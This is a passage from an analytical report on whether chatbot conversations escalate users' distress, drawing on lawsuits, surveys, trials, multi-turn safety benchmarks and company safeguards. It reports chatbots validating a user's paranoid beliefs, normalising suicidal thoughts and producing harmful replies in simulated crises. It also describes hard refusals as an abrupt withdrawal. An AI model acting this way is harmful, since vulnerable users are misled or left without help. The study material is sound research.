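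In the Raine case, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. This ratio doesn't establish amplification, because a chatbot's replies are usually much longer than a teenager's messages, and a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also counts as a mention. The same ratio could come from a chatbot that dwelt on suicide or from one that kept trying to get him help, and both sides say ChatGPT sometimes did offer help.

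The remark about an escape hatch is also calm. Its fault is making a dangerous thought sound ordinary, rather than intensifying the user's emotions. This is closer to the lingering conversation in the minimal model, where the chatbot follows the user's mood without lifting it. In a similar lawsuit, Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a mother alleges that ChatGPT assured her daughter Alice, who later died by suicide, that it would "sit in the darkness" with her, while her family had no idea how badly she was suffering. Good therapists also keep people company in despair, but they have other ways to respond when someone is in danger, and their sessions end.

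The stronger charge in the Raine case is that OpenAI's systems detected the danger, but the flags led to nothing that could have protected Adam and the conversation continued. OpenAI's software did flag his messages, and ChatGPT did give him crisis resources. Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional spirals'*, an account of the log study, is therefore too sweeping when it describes chatbots as having no way to slow a spiralling conversation or direct an unstable person to help. On the day Adam's parents sued, OpenAI committed to strengthening its safeguards in longer conversations.

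Soelberg's conversations are mainly a case of reinforced belief. He was presumably frightened, and a chatbot agreeing that his mother was plotting against him would give him more to fear, so his distress may have risen too. But the chatbot could have reinforced his belief in an even tone. "You're right to be suspicious" expresses hardly any emotion, so making a chatbot less expressive would not be enough to remove this danger. His earlier troubles make it hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed. The allegation that it played a role in his choice of target is more specific than the claim that it made him ill, and could be tested by checking the full logs to see whether he or the chatbot first connected his mother to the plot.

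Habib's case fits the escalation account worst. His lawyers describe a boy who wasn't in distress when the conversations began, and a chatbot that discussed philosophy with him. If they are right, the harm came from an idea presented calmly to someone too young to put it in perspective. But teenagers can hide despair from their families, and the police, who found no emotional cause, may have missed one. A boy already wondering whether life was worth living might also have sought out these conversations. The father's count of 32 doesn't distinguish the boy's uses of the words from the chatbot's, or one sense from another, and "flourishing" would come up in almost any discussion of Aristotle. "Unprompted" is the most important claim in the lawyers' account, and it should be possible to check it against the chat log.

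## Does chatbot use worsen distress, or do distressed people use chatbots more?

People who use chatbots heavily tend to be lonelier and more distressed than people who don't. Chatbot use could be making them feel worse, or they could be turning to chatbots because they already feel bad. Both could also be true. Dohnány and colleagues describe a loop in which lonely people have longer chats and become lonelier as a result.

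The correlation between chatbot use and distress can't show which causes the other. It could exist even if chatbots help, just as people who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't. In a national survey of 1,009 young Americans, reported by The Washington Times (2026), those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were also more likely to ask a chatbot for advice, presumably because troubled young people try both.

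Each explanation predicts something different about timing and about experiments:

| Explanation | If researchers follow people over time | If researchers randomly assign more or less use |
|---|---|---|
| Use worsens distress | Heavier use comes before a rise in distress | People assigned more use end up worse |
| Distress drives use | Distress comes before heavier use | The amount of use makes no difference to distress |
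| Both | Each comes before a rise in the other | People assigned more use end up worse, perhaps only if they were vulnerable |

Experiments provide stronger evidence than the order in which chatbot use and distress appear. Someone who loses a job might start using a chatbot more that week and become depressed a month later, without the chatbot contributing to the depression.

### What ChatGPT's own data show

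*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined an analysis of real ChatGPT use with a randomised trial.

To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations. Software checked more than 3 million of them for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Users counted as heavy if they were among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on any single day.

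Even in this group, most people rarely or never showed most of the signs. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the signs mostly stayed level or declined, though they increased for a few users. This counts against the idea that heavy use draws most people into increasingly emotional conversations. But the software recorded what people said, not how they felt, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in users' lives caused the increases.

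The same study illustrates how correlations can mislead. In a separate set of nearly 400,000 conversations, most of the emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice chats as in text chats. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that speaking caused more of these signs. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose to speak.

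### The four-week trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the 28 days, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or whatever they liked, which made nine groups of about 109. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

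Randomisation supports only the comparisons between these groups. In the early reports, people with either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people with text, once the analysis adjusted for time spent using the chatbot. That adjustment weakens the randomisation, because if an engaging voice keeps some people talking longer, voice and text users with the same hours may no longer be comparable. A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of any assigned condition.

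The trial therefore doesn't show that voice is better or worse than text, or that an engaging persona is more harmful than a reserved one. It could have missed small effects, because a trial with about 327 people using each type of chatbot can reliably detect only differences of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation or more.

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start, but they also socialised less. The trial can't establish whether ChatGPT caused either change, because there was no comparison group without a chatbot. Phang and colleagues say they would change this.

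The results on heavy use are correlations, because people chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the daily minimum. Those who used it more ended up lonelier, socialised less, and reported more dependence and problematic use. The link was fairly weak. Time spent with the chatbot had a correlation of −0.217 with the change in socialising, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation.

There are hints of influence in both directions. People who socialised less at the start of the trial went on to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and longer use predicted less socialising at the end, even after adjusting for how much people socialised at the start. But the trial didn't record everything that happened to participants during the month, and some events could affect both chatbot use and socialising. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might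 talk to ChatGPT more and go out less.

Design may also affect how much people use a chatbot. Among the top tenth of participants by time spent, the most common combination was the engaging voice with no set topic. That group has only about 98 people, so the result is only a reason to test this in a larger study.

### Which comes first in young people?

The best-known evidence on which comes first suggests that distress drives chatbot use. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology Panic*, followed Chinese adolescents and estimated cross-lagged effects, the method that Heffner and colleagues applied to single conversations. According to Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. Two motives, escaping from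 feelings and seeking social connection, mediated the link.

This is evidence against a large, general harm, but it doesn't rule out harm to a few adolescents, or harm that appears and fades between questionnaires. "AI dependence" is also a broad term. A pupil who feels unable to do homework without a chatbot may have little in common with one who talks to a companion chatbot all night.

*Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* reports a study that questioned students three times. More dependent students were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, which in turn went with less anxiety. The paper treats this as evidence against a simple path from use to harm, but not as proof that dependence protects anyone. The definition of "dependence" matters here. The scale covers things like needing reassurance from AI and worrying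 about being replaced by it, so high scorers may just be students who are busy with their coursework.

Most other studies questioned people only once. Abesadze and colleagues summarise a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students in which chatbot users were more often depressed than non-users, but there was no way to tell whether the depression or the chatbot use came first. Nagata and colleagues report that, in one survey of young adults, those who used AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious, while those who used it for learning were less so. This could be because unhappy people seek support, or because emotional conversations do harm and homework help doesn't.

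### What 3,466 teenagers reported

Hinduja and Patchin (2026) surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 for *Risks and harms of conversational artificial intelligence (CAI) chatbot use among US youth*. Nagata and colleagues report that 14.7% of these teenagers said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. This is a serious problem even if the true figures are half as large.

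It is unclear whether these percentages are shares of chatbot users or of all teenagers surveyed. *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots*, a press release from Hinduja's university, Florida Atlantic, says that 47.1% reported at least one of 13 harms, but describes this as a share of users in one place and of all teenagers surveyed in another. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) treats it as a share of users. That seems more likely, because only 60.2% of the teenagers had ever used a chatbot, and if 47.1% of everyone surveyed had reported a harm, that would be nearly four in five users. If the 14.7% is also a share of users, it represents about 307 teenagers, or 9% of everyone surveyed.

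Gallagher describes the teenagers as exposed to messages promoting self-harm or suicide, which is broader than being personally encouraged. A teenager might answer yes to the survey because a villain in a role-play taunted them, because they goaded the chatbot to see what it would do, or because it earnestly told them to hurt themselves. Researchers could tell these cases apart from chat logs, but not from survey answers.

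Boys, 13-year-olds and heterosexual teenagers reported many of the harms more often. The researchers found the result for heterosexual teenagers counterintuitive, because earlier work had found that LGBTQ+ teenagers face more risk online. Perhaps younger boys provoke chatbots more. Some teenagers also give joke answers in surveys, which distorts estimates of rare experiences the most. If 3% of respondents ticked every harm for fun, they would account for about a fifth of the 14.7%. The survey could also undercount harms, since a teenager who had acted on a chatbot's encouragement might not want to admit it.

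Researchers can measure chatbot use better by recording it than by asking people about it. Maheux et al. (2026) recorded young people's use from their keystrokes, and call for studies that combine such records with measures of well-being. Even a perfect count of harmful messages would not show how they affected the people who read them.

### What a small percentage means

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same estimate for signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the suicide estimate amounts to 1.2 million people, which All Global News' *Three in 10 US teens use AI chatbots every day* reports as more than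 a million. The estimate for psychosis or mania amounts to 560,000.

These weekly figures can't simply be turned into yearly ones. The yearly suicide figure could range from 1.2 million people, if the same people appear every week, to about 62 million, if they are different each time. The estimates for psychosis and mania are also very sensitive to false positives. Software that wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand would produce about 800,000 false alarms a week, more than OpenAI's whole estimate.

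The figures also don't show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. Many people have suicidal thoughts without a chatbot contributing to them. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites a 2023 government survey in which 20.4% of US high-school students had considered attempting suicide and 9.5% had attempted it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of ChatGPT's users were suicidal for two weeks each year and always told the chatbot. About 0.15% of users (4% × 2/52) would then appear in OpenAI's count in any given week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on them.

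To learn whether ChatGPT affects distress, researchers would need to know what the rate would have been among the same people without it. OpenAI would see 0.15% whether ChatGPT had raised the rate from 0.12%, adding 240,000 people a week, or lowered it from 0.18%, sparing the same number. The comparison is hard to make because people who don't use ChatGPT leave no messages to count, and some users may tell a chatbot things they would never disclose in a survey.

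The numbers are still relevant to responsibility for the replies, whatever made the users suicidal. If each of those 1.2 million people received one reply a week and only 1% of the replies were dangerous, there would be 12,000 dangerous replies a week.

### Evidence of benefit

The strongest evidence that a chatbot can relieve distress comes from chatbots built for that purpose. Psychiatric News (2025) describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot trained on simulated therapy dialogues written by a team of experts, including a psychiatrist and a psychologist. The trial enrolled 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. The researchers gave 106 of them access to Therabot and prompted them to use it daily for four weeks, while the others waited for access. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group.

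A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people using Therabot also had daily attention and the hope of getting better. The trial didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist or with ChatGPT. The result shows that a carefully designed chatbot can help people who are unwell, but not that a general assistant or a role-play character does.

Companion chatbots have a more mixed record. In a one-week experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that talking to one reduced loneliness. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (92 of 406) than the control group (59 of 421), so the experiment would overstate the benefit if people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to leave. The researchers matched the remaining participants on demographics, which wouldn't fix this, but they also repeated the analysis with the dropouts included and report that it supported their conclusion.

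In that experiment, loneliness fell slightly more among people who sent more messages, the opposite of the pattern in the MIT trial. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use in either study. People may write more because they find the chats comforting or because their month is going badly, so heavier use could easily correlate with either less or more loneliness.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days, a comparison the MIT trial lacked. They found no significant overall effect on people's social lives, though with so few participants the study could have detected only fairly large effects. Still, the result doesn't fit well with the claim that a few weeks with a companion chatbot pulls the average person away from friends and family.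 It also gives little support to claims of a lasting social benefit, although people report being happier straight after a conversation.

Users are often positive about chatbots. In the national survey of 1,009 young Americans in November 2025, 91.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it helpful, though chatbots' tendency to affirm users may have influenced the answer (AJMC, 2026). Adolescents interviewed for *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* seemed embarrassed about talking to chatbots, but one called them "surprisingly helpful when you have nobody else to talk to".

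In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, published in 2024 by Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 3% said that the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. Nobody can check whether those students would have recovered anyway, or count the users who felt worse because of Replika and quit before the survey. But it would be inconsistent to accept teenagers' reports that a chatbot encouraged self-harm and dismiss these students' reports. Both are evidence of what people experienced, but neither shows how often chatbots harm or help users.

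### Average users and a vulnerable minority

A few weeks of ordinary chatbot use probably has little effect on the average adult's loneliness or social life, because any large harm or benefit would probably have shown up in the trials. The effects could be very different over a year of use, or in children, who were not included in these trials.

An average can also hide serious harm to a small group of users. If 98% of users improve by a twentieth of a standard deviation and 2% get worse by a full standard deviation, the average rises slightly, and a trial would show either no effect or a small benefit.

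Trials of this size also can't rule out rare crises. Even if none of the 981 people who completed the MIT trial had suffered a crisis because of the chatbot, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3% a month. Among 800 million users, that would be 2.4 million people each month. Trials also usually exclude or lose the people at greatest risk, so the real uncertainty is wider.

Nagata and colleagues cite a survey of 1,003 young adults in which those at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI intensively. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) describe a review of Danish psychiatric records that identified 38 patients with apparent harm from chatbot use, most often delusions, suicidality or self-harm. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it plausible that a psychiatric vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively,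 which then worsens their condition.

The best reading of the evidence so far is probably that distress leads people to chatbots, which then make vulnerable people worse, but the first claim is better supported than the second. Several surveys and at least one longitudinal study suggest that distress leads people to chatbots. The evidence that chatbots then make vulnerable people worse is mostly case reports, chat logs and theory. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) found no study that had followed young chatbot users over time to see whether their suicide risk or willingness to seek help changed. A court deciding what caused one person's death can examine that person's messages and medical history, but it has no reliable rate of harm to compare them with.

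## Can escalation be detected and interrupted?

A suicide filter that checks each message separately would not flag any of the lonely man's messages, from "Feeling a bit lonely" to "I am invisible", because the warning sign is how they change.

Human services can also misjudge risk when they assess incidents separately. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a British government analysis of domestic homicide reviews. In six reviews, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. Some police assessments had covered only the latest incident.

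*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety tests should judge the whole dialogue, including when warning signs first appear, how they build up and whether the chatbot's safety measures last. A test that scored only the last reply could give full marks both to a chatbot that stays steady for 30 turns and to one that encourages a delusion for 29 turns and then gives a hotline number.

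Some evidence suggests that risky replies come in runs. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) applied a detector to multi-turn conversations about delusions. When the detector flagged a risk factor in one reply, it was more likely than usual to flag the same factor in the next. Several flags in a row are therefore more informative than one, and according to the paper, a single flag is not enough evidence of harm.

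It is harder to detect when a risk began than whether a conversation contains one. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a safety system that agreed almost perfectly with clinical annotators on whether a conversation contained risk, but less well on the turn at which the risk began. Even the annotators chose the same turn in only 61.3% of the conversations where at least two of them saw a risk. This matters for interruption because scoring whole conversations counts an alarm as a success even if it comes ten turns late.

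### Reading a reply's emotional direction

Park and colleagues built GAUGE, a detector that runs while the chatbot is writing. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, including those it doesn't use. A model writing "Eight months of being invisible!" might also assign an unusually high probability to "abandoned" or "hopeless", even if neither word appears in the reply. GAUGE uses these probabilities to estimate where the reply is heading emotionally.

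It works in four steps:

1. At each point in the reply, GAUGE finds the log-probability of every word on a list from the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a dictionary of words with emotional associations.
2. It averages these values over the reply. The result is a profile, z, with one number for each word on the list.
3. Before use, the researchers calibrate a set of weights, λ, on dialogues with a "safe" or "harmful" label. After each dialogue, λ becomes (1 − β)λ + αSẑ. Here ẑ is the profile scaled to length 1, S is +1 for harmful and −1 for safe, α sets how far each dialogue moves the weights, and β sets how quickly older dialogues fade. The weights gradually come to resemble the profile of a harmful reply.
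4. In a live chat, GAUGE calculates cos(λ, z), which is higher the more closely the reply's profile matches the harmful pattern. A second score measures how far the word probabilities exceed their usual levels, with more weight on the words that λ links to harm.

GAUGE adds only 2–3% to the running time because it uses probabilities the model has already calculated. Outsiders usually can't run it on a company's chatbot because they don't have access to those probabilities.

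Park and colleagues tested GAUGE with a small Llama model on DiaSafety, a collection of dialogues in which the harm usually depends on context, such as a reply that ignores a danger. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful example above a random safe one (0.5 is no better than guessing). GAUGE scored 0.67, compared with 0.59 for Llama Guard, a standard safety filter. Two filters for hateful or toxic language scored 0.51 and 0.34.

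GAUGE therefore did better than ordinary filters, but it still ranked about a third of the pairs wrongly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful dialogues caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.64. Results from the filters that did no better than guesswork suggest that about 46% of the test dialogues were harmful, in which case flagging every dialogue would score about 0.63.

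A second test, MinorBench, used 299 requests unsuitable for children. GAUGE let through 6% of them and Llama Guard let through 97%. All the requests were harmful, so this test doesn't measure how often GAUGE blocks harmless ones.

Another limitation of GAUGE is that the "trajectory" it follows runs through the words of one reply, not from one turn to the next. Earlier messages affect the probabilities, but GAUGE doesn't check whether its score rises over the conversation. A company could record the score after each reply and look for a rise, but neither test shows how well that would work.

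GAUGE can also rate kind replies as risky. Park and colleagues acknowledge that "I understand why you feel hopeless" might receive a high risk score because of its negative words. A company that used such a detector to block replies could end up with a chatbot that avoids mentioning users' feelings.

### Tests over many turns

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 reported cases of serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 turned these into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, genders and incomes, and wrote each user's messages in advance so that the symptoms worsened in stages. Four models answered the messages, producing 157,054 turns. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely.

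Of the replies judged, 53% improved the situation and 37% made it worse. The choice of model mattered far more than the user's age, gender or income. On average, 87% of GPT-5's replies helped, compared with 26% for Euryale, a model that hobbyists adapted for role-play. The models handled depression and suicide best, and homicide and addiction worst.

The chatbots also tended to do worse early on. GPT-5's replies helped 76% of the time at the first stage of distress and 93% at the fourth. This is unfortunate because an escalation is probably easiest to interrupt near the start. The judge wasn't given the earlier conversation, though, so it could have missed replies that were harmful only because of what came before. It was given a description of the expected harm, which may have made it stricter.

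*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested products as the public uses them. A language model played six users, each at two stages of crisis: passive thoughts of suicide and explicit planning. It held 960 conversations of 20 turns with Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants. GPT-5.4 judged whether each chatbot recognised the risk and counted nine types of harmful behaviour, such as validating a harmful belief or drawing the user away from other people.

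| Chatbot | Conversations in which it recognised the risk | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 82.5% |
| Replika and the Character.AI characters | 44–58% | 76.7–92.5% |

Recognising the risk did not prevent harmful replies. Grok recognised it about as often as Claude, but was eight times as likely to reach five harmful behaviours. Among the general assistants, recognition correlated only weakly with fewer harmful replies (−0.165). Companion apps often listened without judgement but referred the user to crisis help only 5.4% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants. Even the two safest models did something harmful at least once in nearly half of their conversations.

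As users' crises deepened from passive thoughts to planning, the share of GPT-5.5's conversations with at least five harmful behaviours fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average rose from 6 to 18 harmful behaviours per conversation.

Six experts reviewed the definitions of these behaviours but did not check the judge's labels on the transcripts. Only four of the six agreed with the definition of replacing professional care, the behaviour that increased most in the companion apps at the planning stage. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the gap between Grok and Claude is too large for the definitions to explain.

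Peart and colleagues isolated the effect of spreading out the signs of distress. With three community mental health workers, they wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and gives five hints of distress, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well". The user gives all five hints in the 21st message or one every five messages, so the model has received the same information by the 21st message either way. Two of the workers had set the minimum response they would expect, from a gentle suggestion of support to putting the user's safety before the task.

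| Model | Met the standard with hints together | Met the standard with hints spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers barely changed their expectations when the hints were spread out, but all six models responded more weakly. The standard was demanding. GPT-5.5 met it 3% of the time, but still suggested some kind of support in 71% of these conversations. Grok didn't acknowledge the distress at all in 57%.

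GPT-5.5 did well in Liao and colleagues' test but badly in Peart and colleagues' test, probably because users in the first talked about suicide, while users in the second talked mostly about dinner. The model seems to respond well when users state their distress directly but poorly when they mention it in passing. Peart and colleagues tested the models through a developer interface, with no system prompt and with extended reasoning off, so ChatGPT itself might behave differently.

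### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Tests with prewritten user messages can show what a chatbot writes to someone in distress, but not whether its reply would have calmed them, because the messages stay the same whatever the chatbot says. In the minimal model, this sets q to zero. If a chatbot asks Peart and colleagues' user how she is coping, she keeps writing about the pasta. In Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' scenarios, the user gets worse however good the replies are.

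The simulated users in Liao and colleagues' study did respond, but each persona included a planned path of escalation, so a good reply might not have changed that path. A real person might feel better, get annoyed or close the app. The simulated conversations were also unrealistically short. In pilot tests, most had converged by about 15 turns, whereas real conversations can run to thousands.

Simulated users probably also make distress too easy to detect, because researchers often tell them to show particular symptoms, while real people hide things. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which one model responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. Morrin and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists, write that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least, and that two people in very different states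 can write similar things.

One proposal is to ask real participants, after a short chat, how certain and agitated they feel and how much they want to continue, and then find out how they slept. Another is to link donated transcripts to patients' health records. Until someone does these studies, simulations are better at exposing dangerous chatbots than at certifying safe ones. A reply that encourages suicide is unacceptable whoever receives it, but a reply that satisfies the judge scoring a simulation might still fail to help a real person.

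### What companies have deployed

OpenAI has published the most detail about its safeguards. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), the company acknowledged that these safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might offer a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should prevent. The company also admitted that its filters sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were.

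OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out plans to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to introduce parental controls. On 3 October, the company updated ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's own standards, depending on the type of problem. Clinicians who compared more than 1,800 replies found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

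These are substantial improvements, but they describe ChatGPT's replies, not what happened to users. Their size also depends on the test. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. A score of 95% can't rise by half, so the later test must have been harder or have measured something different. OpenAI did not publish the starting score for the later test.

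The May update also introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns about suicide, self-harm or violence. They would not cover a user whose mania or delusion is growing without any sign of these dangers.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users after many people complained, and withdrew it again in February 2026. The withdrawal removed the model behind most of the identifiable chats in Moore and colleagues' logs, but also a companion that some people loved.

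Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. This limit works only if the company can tell who is under 18, and it does not protect adults. In Liao and colleagues' test, an elderly widow planning suicide had the worst average, encountering 33.4 harmful behaviours per conversation with a Character.AI character called Bully Cheerleader.

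Two of OpenAI's safeguards bring in another person. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can't read the conversations, but may receive an alert if software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults, who can nominate a friend or relative. The nominee must accept within a week. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then aim to review the case in less than an hour and decide whether to send the contact a brief alert without any chat details.

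An alert to a nominated contact could break the loop of isolation that Dohnány and colleagues describe. But users have to set up the feature before they need it, and those with nobody to nominate may be the most dependent on the chatbot. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that the setup may be difficult for someone in crisis.

The protections for teenagers have also had poor reviews. In October 2026, Chakarian covered a report that the alerts to parents had not worked as intended (*ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, 2026). The same month, the child safety group Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026). On 30 October, OpenAI announced tighter limits on what ChatGPT tells teenagers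 about weapons and more safeguards against violence for all users. It expected to start introducing these changes within weeks (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards*, 2026).

### What intervening can cost

Most alarms about a rare danger will be false, even if the detector is good. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both figures are invented). OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show such signs in a given week, which would be 1,500 in a million. The detector would flag 1,350 of them and almost 10,000 other people, so about seven in eight alarms would be false. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

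Human review can remove many false alarms, but it means a stranger reads some of a user's most private messages. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), its reviewers have limited access to user information and work under confidentiality rules. Review may still make users less open. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment in which people talked to a virtual interviewer. Those who thought it was fully automated were less afraid to disclose things, and showed more sadness, than those who thought a person was involved. If users learn that staff may read their chats, some of those most in need of help may stop mentioning suicide.

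Calling the police is the most drastic option. In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It does notify them when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people. A police visit could save a life, but it can also cause harm. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' 18 cases include a Florida man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who had become attached to a chatbot. Police shot him dead when he charged at them with a knife.

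A policy of reporting threats might also have missed Soelberg, whose public chats show paranoid beliefs but no plan to kill his mother. Reporting every user with such beliefs would send police to many frightened people who would never hurt anyone.

Doing too little for fear of these drawbacks is also dangerous, and so is withdrawing abruptly. Many chatbots respond to talk of suicide with a hard refusal, which Morrin and colleagues compare to a psychotherapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. Abrupt endings in psychotherapy tend to go with worse outcomes. People who call crisis lines often improve while someone stays with them, and an unplanned disconnection can interrupt that recovery. This evidence comes from human relationships, so it doesn't prove that a chatbot's refusal does harm, but it is a good reason not to assume that refusing is safe.

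Intrusive safeguards could also drive away people whom chatbots help. In a British poll that Peart and colleagues cite, 20% of those who had used a chatbot for their mental health said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. In the same poll, 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide. Neither users nor the company can easily tell in advance which group a user will be in.

### Comparing the ways to interrupt

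The minimal model gives a rough comparison of the options. In the spiralling conversation, the user's mood starts at −3 and falls to −5 if nothing changes.

| Response | Change in the model | Mood after three rounds | Where it ends | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less expressive reply | r falls from 0.9 to 0.45 | −3.3 | About −3.8 | Seems cold after a painful disclosure |
| Steadying reply | r falls to 0.45 and b rises to 1.5 | −0.9 | About 3.1 | Sounds false to someone in despair |
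| Break | No replies, so q = 0 | −1.6 | About −1.3 | Leaves the person alone |
| Handover to a person | Someone else's influence replaces the chatbot's | Depends on the person | Depends on the person | False alarms, loss of privacy, delay |

In this example, making the chatbot less expressive stops the runaway escalation but leaves the user slightly worse off than when he started. He does better with no chatbot at all, because even a flat reply matches his low mood without improving it. The example supports lowering the emotional intensity of replies only if the chatbot also offers something that helps.

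A chatbot can detect escalation and interrupt it with a steadying reply. In an example from OpenAI, a terrified user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply acknowledges his fear, tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers a grounding exercise and suggests that he talk to a friend, relative or professional. It also invites him to keep chatting, which could help him through the night or make him more reliant on the chatbot. The model's figures for a steadying reply are probably too optimistic because they assume a more positive tone always helps.

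A break is simple to introduce, and ChatGPT already suggests one in very long sessions. In 2023, Microsoft temporarily capped the length of Bing chats after finding that long ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone. Unless memory brings them back, a new chat also removes the chatbot's own earlier replies, which drove much of the rising frustration in *Gemma Needs Help*. But the calculation assumes that the user's mood fades in the same way once he is alone, and a lonely person may ruminate instead. A forced break would be a poor response to someone who has just disclosed a suicide plan.

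Handing the conversation to a human makes most sense when a user may need emergency help, because a human can ask follow-up questions, stay with the user and get that help. This works only if someone is available and the user accepts the contact, so a phone number at the end of a reply is not enough if the user doesn't call it.

Experts don't always agree on the best response. In a study that Peart and colleagues cite, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because they differed over whether to put safety, engagement or cultural context first. But a company doesn't need the same certainty for every response. A chatbot can respond to weak signs of escalation with a gentler reply and a question about how the user is sleeping, because a false alarm then does little harm. An alert to a relative needs stronger evidence, and a call to the police needs the strongest.

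## What must a plaintiff show to hold a chatbot's maker liable?

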